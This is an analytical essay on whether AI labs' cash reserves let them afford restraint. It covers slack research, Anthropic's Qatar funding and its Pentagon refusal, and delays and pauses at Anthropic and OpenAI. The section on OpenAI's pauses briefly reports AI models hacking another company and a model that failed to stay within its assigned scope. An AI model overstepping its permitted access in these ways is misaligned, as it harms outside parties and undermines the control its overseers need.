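and report an inverted U when c is negative and statistically significant. But the curve turns at −b ÷ 2c, and that point may lie beyond any amount of slack that a real firm has. Argilés-Bosch and colleagues checked this for their American manufacturers. Most of the relationships were curved, yet nearly all the turning points fell outside the range of the data, or so near its edge that the curve might never have turned. For overhead and return on assets, for example, the peak was about 5.5 standard deviations below the average firm.

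In the only curve that held up, return on assets rose with equity relative to debt until that ratio was about 0.9 standard deviations above average, and then fell. Roughly 90% of the observations were below that level. Nohria and Gulati studied innovation in departments, not the profits of whole firms, so these results don't refute theirs. But they do show that many reports of a best level of slack may rest on a test that can't establish one.

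Some studies find the opposite curve. *Organizational slack* (Chiu and Liaw, 2009) examined 529 high-tech companies in Taiwan between 1997 and 2005 and reported a U shape in certain circumstances, with firms doing better when they had either a lot of slack or very little. Argilés-Bosch and colleagues note that the study found this U for recoverable slack but inverted Us for available and potential slack.

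Private and young companies resemble OpenAI and Anthropic more closely than old manufacturers do, but the findings on them are also mixed. *Slack Resources and the Performance of Privately Held Firms* (George, 2005) followed 900 private companies and found that different forms of slack had different effects on performance. Some of the evidence fit the idea that slack helps firms, and some fit the rival idea that scarcity makes them use resources better. *Slack resources, firm performance, and the institutional context* (Vanacker, Collewaert and Zahra, 2017) studied 162,633 private European firms and found that financial slack improved performance, with diminishing returns.

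The effect of slack also depends on a company's industry. Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund, in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, tracked 951 new manufacturing firms over nine years and found that financial slack helped profits most in stable industries with little growth. They explain that investors prefer to fund young firms in fast-changing markets, so firms elsewhere have to rely more on their own reserves. The AI market changes very fast. If the finding carries over, a lab's own cash makes less difference to what it can do than the same cash would at a new firm in a stable industry, as long as investors remain willing to fund the lab.

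Meta-analyses find that firms with more slack perform better on average. Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues (2004) pooled 66 studies in *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* and found generally positive relationships. They expected a stronger link in studies that measured slack before performance, since a cause should come before its effect, but found no such difference for recoverable and potential slack. Successful firms also accumulate slack, so some of the correlation may exist because performance produces slack.

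The average link between slack and profitability doesn't allow good predictions about a single company. In the study of American manufacturers, six slack measures, together with sales growth, size and the year, explained 19.7% of the variation in return on assets and only 3.6% of the variation in return on equity.

A lab's past decisions can also create its slack. A lab may be rich because it shipped popular models on time. In that case, its cash balance reflects what it earned by not delaying, and executives could cite that balance as a reason not to delay now. An outsider can still use the balance to show that the lab could afford a delay, but not to show that delays have cost it little.

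Carnes and colleagues pooled results from earlier studies and found that slack affects performance partly through competitive behavior, meaning how aggressively firms act against rivals and how complex their set of moves is. This finding poses the most difficulty for anyone who expects slack to produce restraint. At a lab, typical competitive moves are a new model, a price cut or a large order for chips. Refusing a contract could also be a competitive move if it attracts customers or staff who approve, but that would be an unusual use of slack.

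Slack can also support work with no quick return. Suzuki distinguishes the search for a fix to a current problem from "slack search", in which firms use spare resources on experiments with distant, uncertain benefits. Safety research is often like this, and so is research on much more capable models. Extra money could expand both, so rising safety spending alone doesn't show that a lab has become more cautious overall.

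The two-industry study of strategy came closest to testing whether slack gives managers discretion. Its theory was that firms with a lot of slack can follow their managers' values, while firms with little must do what their circumstances require. If so, strategies should vary more among high-slack firms in similar circumstances than among low-slack ones, but the study found that this wasn't necessarily the case. Low-slack firms in different circumstances also tended to follow the same strategy, which the theory did not predict. Perhaps the high-slack firms' managers wanted similar things, or perhaps money was not their main limit. If three rich labs all release models at the same pace, either explanation could apply, and we can't tell which from their balance sheets.

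### Whether money buys caution

Critics who point to a lab's wealth often assume that a richer company can be safer. The best-known evidence for this comes from airlines. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986 and found that those with lower operating margins tended to have more accidents and incidents later, particularly if they were small. A struggling airline can save money on maintenance or training, and passengers can't easily tell.

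In *Perils and Profits* (2013), Peter Madsen compared American airlines' profits with the level they were probably aiming for. Accidents and incidents were most common when profits were close to that level, and less common when they were far above or far below it. This may be because managers are most tempted to make small savings on safety when those savings could decide whether the airline meets its target. An airline far above its target doesn't need the savings, and they wouldn't be enough for one far below.

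Madsen's result suggests that a lab's cash balance may be the wrong thing to look at. A lab with $100 billion in cash can still be about to miss a revenue forecast it gave investors. Its executives could then feel strong pressure to release a model before the end of the quarter, even though the company's survival isn't in question. For any disputed release, an outsider should find out what the lab had promised investors and how close it was to delivering.

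Profit and safety could also go together because good managers produce both. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) addresses this problem by looking at shocks to firms' cash flow as well as at their debts. Injury rates were higher at firms with more debt, and they rose after negative shocks to cash flow and fell after positive ones. Since a shock doesn't reflect how well managers run a firm, the changes after shocks are better evidence that money itself affects safety. Firms with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, so cutting safety cost shareholders money too.

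The airline and injury studies give good reason to worry about a lab that is running short of cash, but much less reason to think that a lab with $200 billion will be safer than one with $100 billion. A firm that has been putting off repairs can use extra money to make them, but additional money helps less once the repairs are done.

Two further differences make these results harder to apply to AI. First, an airline loses its own aircraft and passengers in a crash, and an employer usually bears some of the cost when a worker is hurt. Much of the damage from a misused model could fall on people who have no dealings with the lab and might never be able to trace the harm to the model, so the lab has a weaker financial motive to spend its slack on prevention. Second, airlines can buy much of their safety by hiring mechanics or replacing parts while other planes keep flying. A lab that needs three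 more months to test its best model loses time to its rivals, and its cash can make up for only some of that loss.

In *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link*, Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves (1997) tested more broadly whether companies' conduct is related to their financial performance. They used ratings of how 469 large American companies treated their employees, communities and the environment, among other things. Companies that had performed well financially tended to have better ratings later, which fits the idea that slack pays for good conduct. Companies with better ratings also tended to have better financial results later, so each may support the other. But Waddock and Graves measured profitability rather than slack, and a profitable company may have already committed all its cash.

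The ratings also reward things that a rich company can do without giving up business, such as the donations behind Anthropic's $2 billion charge. The donations are evidence that the company will use its resources for purposes other than growth, but they didn't require it to turn away a customer or hold back a model. A company may be generous with its money while refusing to let a competitor get ahead.

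## Deals that labs accepted or refused

In February 2026, Anthropic refused the terms on which the US defense department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted to use Claude. Almost six months earlier, Anthropic had accepted money from the Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, although Dario Amodei had admitted to staff that Gulf investment would enrich dictators.

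### Anthropic and Gulf money

In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling Anthropic shares worth more than $1 billion, Anthropic ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Anthropic's founders had the right to reject buyers. The refusal cost Anthropic almost nothing, because the proceeds went to FTX's customers and other investors wanted the shares. It is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic could afford to refuse money meant for itself.

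In July 2025, Amodei told staff in an internal message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, relaying WIRED, contrasts this with his earlier argument that democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". He explained the change by saying that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He also said, according to The American Bazaar, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

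Amodei claims less in the rest of the message than in that line, which sounds like a claim of necessity. He wrote "substantially harder", which doesn't mean impossible, and he was worried about Anthropic's position among its rivals, not its survival. Evidence that Anthropic had cash can't by itself refute a claim of that kind, but an outsider can still check whether Anthropic needed Qatar's investment for the round it was then raising.

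Anthropic first sought $3 billion in a 2025 funding round, but investors were so interested that by midsummer it was considering raising $5 billion at a $170 billion valuation, according to the journalist Sri Muppidi. In mid-August, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the investment firm ICONIQ was leading the round and might invest about $1 billion, and that Anthropic was also talking to QIA and Singapore's state fund. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Up to $10 Billion in New Funding* (2025) put the total at up to $10 billion, again because of strong demand. On September 2, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, including the new money.

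Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), but bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) notes that nobody disclosed how much QIA invested. An outsider can still calculate how large QIA's share must be for the round to have missed its targets without it. If QIA invested *q* billion of the $13 billion, the others invested 13 − *q* billion, which is below the $5 billion target only if *q* is more than 8, and below the $10 billion target only if *q* is more than 3.

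QIA is very unlikely to have invested more than $8 billion. ICONIQ had discussed investing about $1 billion when the round was expected to be $5 billion. If its share grew in proportion to the final $13 billion round, it invested $2.6 billion, and if QIA matched that, everyone else supplied $7.8 billion. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, counted at least 19 named participants and thought the round "could probably have been even bigger". They also describe Anthropic as eager to limit special-purpose vehicles, which pool several investors' money to buy shares together. A company that limits these is probably turning some money away, although Weber and Renbarger don't estimate how much.

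Amodei wrote his message in July, when Anthropic was aiming to raise no more than about $5 billion. When the round closed some six weeks later, in September, Anthropic's executives knew that demand had pushed the total far past that figure. Even if they had believed in July that they needed Gulf money for this round, by September they had good reason to think otherwise, and they could probably still have left QIA out.

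The $5 billion target may understate what Anthropic needed, however. In 2024, Amodei predicted that building a frontier model could cost $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, according to the Greek financial site Euro2day. If so, $5 billion would have paid for half of one model, and Anthropic needed at least some of the extra $8 billion. But it would probably still have had most of that $8 billion without QIA.

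Amodei's mention of $100 billion suggests that he was thinking mainly about later, much larger rounds, and for those his argument was reasonable. Investors putting in $100 billion at a pre-money valuation of $183 billion would have received about 35% of the company, and the largest private round any lab had announced was OpenAI's $40 billion. Nobody in 2025 could have counted on Anthropic's record stock market listing of November 2026. Anthropic did go on to need enormous sums, and other investors provided them, but an outsider who calls the July 2025 forecast foolish for that reason is relying on hindsight.

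Needing $100 billion later doesn't explain why Anthropic had to take Qatar's money in September. It could have waited until other investors ran out. Executives might reply that a fund turned away in 2025 would be less willing to invest in 2027, or would invest in a rival. Both replies are plausible, but neither Amodei's quoted remarks nor the reports about the round contain evidence for them.

Anthropic's critics were mostly unimpressed by the financial argument. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* complains that a company founded to put safety first was now "singing a dramatically different tune". Weber and Renbarger call the Qatari investment a climb-down but are more sympathetic, because competing takes many billions and "you can't always stand on principle". Their own account of the demand for shares weakens that excuse for this round, since Anthropic probably could have closed it without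 QIA and chose not to. The round doesn't show whether Anthropic could have refused all Gulf money for years and remained a leading lab.

### The terms that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The contract limited what the military could do with Claude. After months of argument over those limits, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use" of its models.

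On February 26, 2026, Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company already supported intelligence analysis, modeling and other defense work. He objected to two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. DW reports that he thought the first was incompatible with democratic values and that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for the second. He later told CBS News that Anthropic supported 98% to 99% of the uses the department might want, according to the trade site PPC Land.

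The department describes the limits as much broader. In an interview with CNBC in November, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that most of the department's suppliers develop weapons, so software they can't use for that work puts the department's supply at risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms has some independent support, since Fortune (2026) reported a few days before the refusal that Anthropic also banned the use of its technology in "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications.

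Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic had been willing to give up its wider restrictions and keep only two. Outsiders can't check this because, as thezvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the full terms the department proposed aren't public. According to thezvi, Anthropic was content either to continue under the existing contract or to let the department end it, and offered to help with the transition.

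### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, whose September 2025 funding round had raised 65 times as much. Weber and Renbarger reported that the company expected its annualized revenue to reach $9 billion by the end of that year. Even if the department had paid the full amount in one year, the contract would have supplied about 2% of that revenue.

Anthropic knew it was risking more than the contract. Before it refused, officials had threatened to use a Cold War-era law to force it to comply. They had also threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, which would endanger its sales to other companies. A firm that makes both civilian software and parts for fighter jets might stop using Claude entirely rather than keep it out of only its defense work. In his statement, Amodei said these threats didn't change Anthropic's position.

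An outsider estimating the price of restraint in February would therefore have had to allow for a wide range:

price of refusing = value of the contract + other business lost because of the government's response + legal costs

Refusing the deal cost Anthropic roughly $200 million if it lost no other business, and about $3.2 billion if it lost another $3 billion. The September funding round would have covered the higher figure about four times, before subtracting what Anthropic had since spent or promised to suppliers. Accounts published later suggest that this money was largely unspent, since by mid-2026 Anthropic had used less of investors' money in its whole history than it had raised in that round.

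If the government had successfully compelled Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model, the company could have paid for better lawyers, but no amount of cash would have preserved its discretion.

On February 27, President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by announcing that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3. The Defense Department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work. By September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

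Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera and Reuters. No court has confirmed that figure, and Anthropic has a reason to emphasize the damage because it is suing the government. Its prospectus is more cautious. According to Nolan, it warns that customers could delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts, and that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule.

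Anthropic could bear whatever its refusal cost. In the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the designation, its revenue more than doubled and it made an operating profit. These results show that refusing did not ruin the company within months, but they don't show that it lost little, because it might have grown even faster without the dispute. Investors also seem to have tolerated the refusal, since they bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in November while the dispute was still unresolved.

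Anthropic's executives may also have expected a smaller loss than they suffered. The military was relying on Claude and, according to Freedom Bunker, kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic could reasonably have hoped that the department would compromise with a supplier it couldn't quickly replace. In that case, the refusal was partly a bargaining move and is weaker evidence of how much Anthropic was knowingly willing to lose, though it is equally good evidence of what the company could survive.

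### Two courts and an open case

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, a district court in California set aside the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing it.

In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulated the product by training Claude to decline certain tasks, regardless of its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal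 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic remains subject to the ban despite its victory in California because the government needed to win only one of the two cases, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court hadn't decided. Morse (2026) thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court has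 reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

If the ruling stands, refusing will become riskier for every lab. In February 2026, executives could hope that a court would strike down any retaliation. A lab that faces the same demand in 2027 would have to assume that the government can lawfully exclude it. That lab might have less discretion than Anthropic had, even with far more cash.

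### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's dispute reached a crisis point. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, OpenAI had previously supplied the government only for unclassified work.

OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes". It also says the agreement protects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes decisions without human approval. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's.

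OpenAI says that it can enforce these limits through the way it supplies its models. The department can use them only through the cloud, so it can't install one on a drone that has to work without a connection. OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that check how people use a model, and says that they let it verify for itself that the department respects the limits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports OpenAI's claim that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

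Critics doubt that the limits would hold under existing laws and policies. If a contract permits all lawful purposes and defines its exceptions by reference to the law, the exceptions may forbid only what is already illegal. The government could then gain new uses by changing a policy or interpreting a statute more permissively, without renegotiating with OpenAI. The classifiers could still block such a use, but the department might object that OpenAI was withholding something it had agreed to supply. The classifiers might also count as manipulation under the appeals court's reading of the law.

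| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Classified work before the dispute | Already supplying it | None |
| The department's demand | All lawful uses | All lawful uses |
| Limits the lab says it wants | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | The same two, and no high-stakes decisions without human approval |
| How the lab enforces them | Contract terms and the model's training | Contract terms, cloud-only access and its own classifiers |
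| Answer | Refused | Accepted |

Neither lab needed the department's money to survive. OpenAI began the year with about $40 billion in cash, and in February investors pledged far more. It explained the agreement by saying that it wanted "the people defending the United States to have the best tools", and didn't claim that it had no choice. Critics who disagree with OpenAI therefore need to answer its reasons, because evidence that it could have survived without the money would only rebut a claim of necessity.

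The comparison would be most useful if both labs had received the same offer. Anthropic's refusal would then be good evidence that a well-funded lab could turn that offer down, and OpenAI's acceptance would seem to reflect different judgment or values. The offers were similar in that the department had said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted any lawful use.

However, the two offers may have differed in important ways. OpenAI says it asked the department to make its terms available to all AI companies, but that request isn't evidence that the department offered them to Anthropic. If the department let OpenAI run its own classifiers but would have refused Anthropic the same arrangement, OpenAI accepted a better deal than the one Anthropic turned down. The department was about to lose its main supplier of classified AI, which may have made it more generous to the next one.

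The labs also stood to lose different things. Anthropic was defending limits in a contract it already had, while OpenAI had no classified work to give up. But OpenAI could see how the government was treating a company that refused. A similar designation might have complicated OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing, and much of Amazon's promised investment was about to depend on that listing. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, which suggests that it took the threat to the industry seriously, but it hasn't said that fear of similar treatment influenced its decision.

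These differences make it hard to attribute the two labs' answers to the Pentagon to their values alone, but they weaken the narrower conclusion about money less. Anthropic refused, at a cost it estimates in the billions, and kept growing, so OpenAI could not plausibly have argued that a lab of its size would collapse if it did the same.

### Why a refusal is better evidence

Suppose that an outsider gives even odds that a lab was free to refuse a deal. Free labs often accept deals because they like them, so suppose that they accept 60% of the time, while constrained labs always accept. If the lab accepts, the probability that it was free becomes

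(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

The acceptance lowers the probability from 50% to 37.5%, which leaves the question open. The 60% is invented, but any figure well above zero gives a similar result. If the lab refuses, survives and keeps the support of its controllers, the outsider knows it had discretion, because discretion means being able to refuse without losing either.

A refusal also gives a minimum estimate of the lab's room to act. If refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic $3 billion, Anthropic had at least $3 billion of room. Its rejection of Saudi buyers in 2024 cost it almost nothing, so that minimum is near zero. Costly refusals are therefore more useful to an outsider, but their costs can take time to appear. In March 2026 nobody could be sure that Anthropic would come through its dispute with the government in good financial health, but by November there was little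 doubt.

Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon in February 2026 does not show that it could have refused Qatar's investment in September 2025, because its revenue grew quickly in between and the two refusals would have had different consequences. Judging whether it could have refused Qatar still depends on estimates of QIA's share of the round and of how much other investors would have paid. If Anthropic had left QIA out and closed the round at $11 billion or $12 billion, outsiders would have known within days that it could raise that much without QIA.

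## Releases and training runs that labs delayed

A delay can show that a lab had a choice just as well as a refusal can, if the lab could have gone ahead on the original date. A lab that postpones something it wasn't ready to do gives up nothing. An outsider judging the delays of 2026 therefore has to ask what each lab would otherwise have done and what it lost by waiting.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

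In 2023, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could contain their risks, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, says the policy also required the company to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe.

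Anthropic judged its own compliance, and breaking the policy carried no outside penalty except damage to its reputation. The company argued that the policy gave it a commercial reason to finish its safeguards on time, because having to hold back a model could lose it customers. "We really don't want to impact customers," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in May 2025. Later that month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards already in place, so outsiders didn't learn what a pause would have cost. Critics already worried that labs would abandon such policies as competition grew.

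On February 12, 2026, Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. A new version of the policy took effect on February 24. It dropped the pledge to pause and included goals that the company would publish and grade itself against. According to Tech Trenches, Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world doesn't become safer when one company pauses while the rest of the industry keeps moving quickly.

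The dates suggest the criticism that Anthropic gave up the pledge just when it could best afford to keep it. Its annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). A six-month pause that wiped out all of that revenue would have cost $4.5 billion, and the new funding round alone would have covered the loss more than six times.

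A pause could have cost Anthropic more in lost growth. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* puts revenue at about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue reached about $17 billion in the third. If a pause had frozen revenue at the first-quarter level from April to September, Anthropic would have taken in about $19 billion less. The $30 billion would have covered that loss too, but nobody knew in February how fast revenue would grow, and Anthropic had raised the money for other purposes.

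But Anthropic's bank balance doesn't disprove Kaplan's claim, because he didn't say that the company lacked the money. He may have meant that Anthropic would lose its place among the leading labs if it paused alone, and slack has only a limited bearing on that claim. He also argued that a lone pause wouldn't make anyone safer, an argument that would apply equally to a lab with unlimited money. To test that argument, an outsider needs evidence about rivals, such as how soon they would have matched the paused model and whether any of them would have slowed down in response.

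Slack is better evidence against the claim that investors wouldn't fund a lab bound by such a pledge, though Kaplan didn't make that claim. Investors put $30 billion into Anthropic while the pledge was still in force. Some may have known that Anthropic was about to drop it, or never expected Anthropic to use it, but the pledge clearly hadn't deterred them.

Keeping the pledge would also have cost nothing until a model triggered it. If Anthropic's executives saw, for illustration, a 20% chance of a pause that would cost $19 billion, the expected cost of keeping the pledge was $3.8 billion. The pledge itself limited the executives' discretion. Without it they were freer to keep going, but they could no longer tell investors that a published policy required them to stop.

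Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept the pledge at a valuation of $183 billion and had dropped it by $380 billion, but does not claim that the money caused the change. That caution is sensible, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it dropped the pledge, risking far more than a $200 million contract. A company that abandoned its principles whenever they cost it money would probably have accepted those terms.

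### OpenAI's pauses

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* mentions that OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its models hacked another AI company. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, which rewards a model for good results so that it produces them more often. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In late September, after more trouble with its agents, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

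OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the August pause. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and within about two weeks Astra accounted for roughly 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, The Straits Times reports. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. OpenAI might have done even better without the pause, which may have delayed later models more than Astra. Even so, these results count against any executive's claim that a lab can't stop for two weeks without losing its customers.

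OpenAI took a bigger step with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it didn't reliably stay within the scope it had been given in internal tests. The decision may have weakened OpenAI's competitive position somewhat. In late October, thezvi judged that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released its 6.2 models.

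However, the fault was a commercial problem as well as a safety one. Businesses don't want an AI agent with access to their files to act outside its instructions, and some customers would have stayed away or demanded compensation. Restraint therefore cost OpenAI only the revenue it would have kept after these losses, which is less than a working GPT-6.1 would have earned. The case is still better evidence of restraint than Google's shelving of Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was weak at its main tasks, because nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 lacked ability.

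### OpenAI's postponed listing

On September 12, Sam Altman said that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares in 2026. He told Fortune that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Hindustan Times. But OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, and Hindustan Times interpreted the remark as a dig at Anthropic, which was about to list.

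If OpenAI couldn't have listed in 2026, it gave up nothing by announcing that it wouldn't, and the announcement isn't evidence of discretion. If it could have listed in December with effort, it gave up a few months of access to public investors and delayed the payment that Amazon had tied to a listing. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing how far OpenAI had got with its audited accounts and the regulator's questions about its confidential filing. Altman could have been sincere about safety in either case.

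TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* instead attributes OpenAI's decision to postpone its flotation to pressure from Anthropic's successful one. That cannot explain the original decision, because Altman spoke more than two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid selling shares in competition with Anthropic, but it would have had to foresee that competition in September.

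### Did OpenAI pay for its caution in the autumn?

OpenAI's funding round shrank soon after it paused its training and shelved GPT-6.1. A critic of restraint could argue that caution reduced the funding. If investors valued OpenAI less because it held back a model, the lost funding is a cost of restraint, and later executives would be right to fear a similar loss.

The timing fits other causes equally well. Worries about spending on AI infrastructure had also contributed to a large sell-off in technology shares, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*, and Anthropic was preparing to raise a record sum. All of this happened within about two months, so we can't use the dates to separate these influences.

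Investors' complaints to journalists are more informative. TechCentral.ie, relaying the Financial Times, reports that backers objected to OpenAI's valuation, the reliability of its non-binding spending commitments and its ambiguous annualized figures. Some disliked that OpenAI presented a lower valuation as a benefit to them. According to the same account, OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's losses since its founding, though this presumably leaves out the revaluation of Anthropic's notes. None of the reported complaints concerned the pauses or the shelved model. This isn't conclusive, since investors may doubt a valuation partly because the next product is late. But if caution had been the main problem, at least one backer would probably have told a reporter so.

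Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it was also delaying a model that autumn, and it told investors so before they bought a record amount of its shares. OpenAI cut its valuation target by about 11%, while Anthropic listed at about a quarter less than the $2 trillion in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. The two falls aren't strictly comparable because the $2 trillion was talk rather than an offer, but OpenAI's is small enough that it doesn't need a special explanation.

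Even if OpenAI's caution caused the whole gap between the $30 billion it wanted to raise and the $11 billion it had raised by early November, which is unlikely, it could have afforded the $19 billion loss. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September and expected to burn about $40 billion in 2027. That leaves about $60 billion, roughly three times the loss, although OpenAI couldn't have absorbed a loss of that size every year.

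The weak round probably had little to do with the pauses, so it is not evidence that restraint had a cost or that it had none.

### Anthropic weighs a release before its listing

On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. Six days later, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Straits Times that Anthropic was considering a new model before its listing to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to three sources. Some potential investors were asking whether OpenAI might take Anthropic's business customers. One source said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of its decision.

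The report doesn't say that Anthropic cut its testing short or brought a date forward. Claude Opus 5.5, probably the model in question, came out on September 22. If Anthropic had planned that date for months, the rivalry with OpenAI did not affect the release, and the episode shows only that executives considered rivals and investors as well as safety when they discussed it.

If Anthropic had held the model back until after the listing, the main risk would have been a lower share price. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 5% drop would have made shareholders $75 billion poorer on paper. But Anthropic itself would have raised only about $4 billion less, which is 5% of the $79.4 billion it received from the public, and it had about $132 billion in the bank. The $75 billion may give executives who own shares a strong reason to dislike a delay, but it doesn't show that the company couldn't survive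 one.

Anthropic postponed its listing from October to November, according to Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal. Advisers said the extra time would let the company show investors its third-quarter results after Astra's launch. A source said Anthropic chose the new date before the public argument about safety. The company could evidently wait a month for $79 billion when it saw a commercial advantage in waiting.

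How much revenue a lab loses by delaying also depends on whether other labs delay. Hindustan Times argued in September that slower progress would hardly affect Anthropic's revenue, because its existing models are already more than intelligent enough for the businesses that supply most of its income. Existing investors told The Wall Street Journal much the same. Yet developers on OpenRouter moved their spending to OpenAI within days of Astra's release. The argument that old models will keep selling is strongest if every lab slows down, because customers then have no better model to switch to. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers who can switch easily, though large companies take longer to replace a supplier.

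### One training delay, disclosed twice

In its October 26 prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had decided to delay pretraining its next frontier base model "for more than a month". Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. On November 30, in a second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. His reasons were to secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions and values. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

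The delay in the October prospectus and the one Amodei described in November are almost certainly the same. Both concern pretraining of the next frontier model, both give theft of the weights as a reason, and "more than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also treats the two statements as describing one delay. The main evidence against this is that some October news reports said Anthropic had already paused training for over a month, which would make the later delay a second one. But the prospectus describes a choice to delay, which a company can make before the original date arrives, and nobody has reported two postponements. In November, Amodei was probably describing the plan that investors had read about in October, with the delay lengthened.

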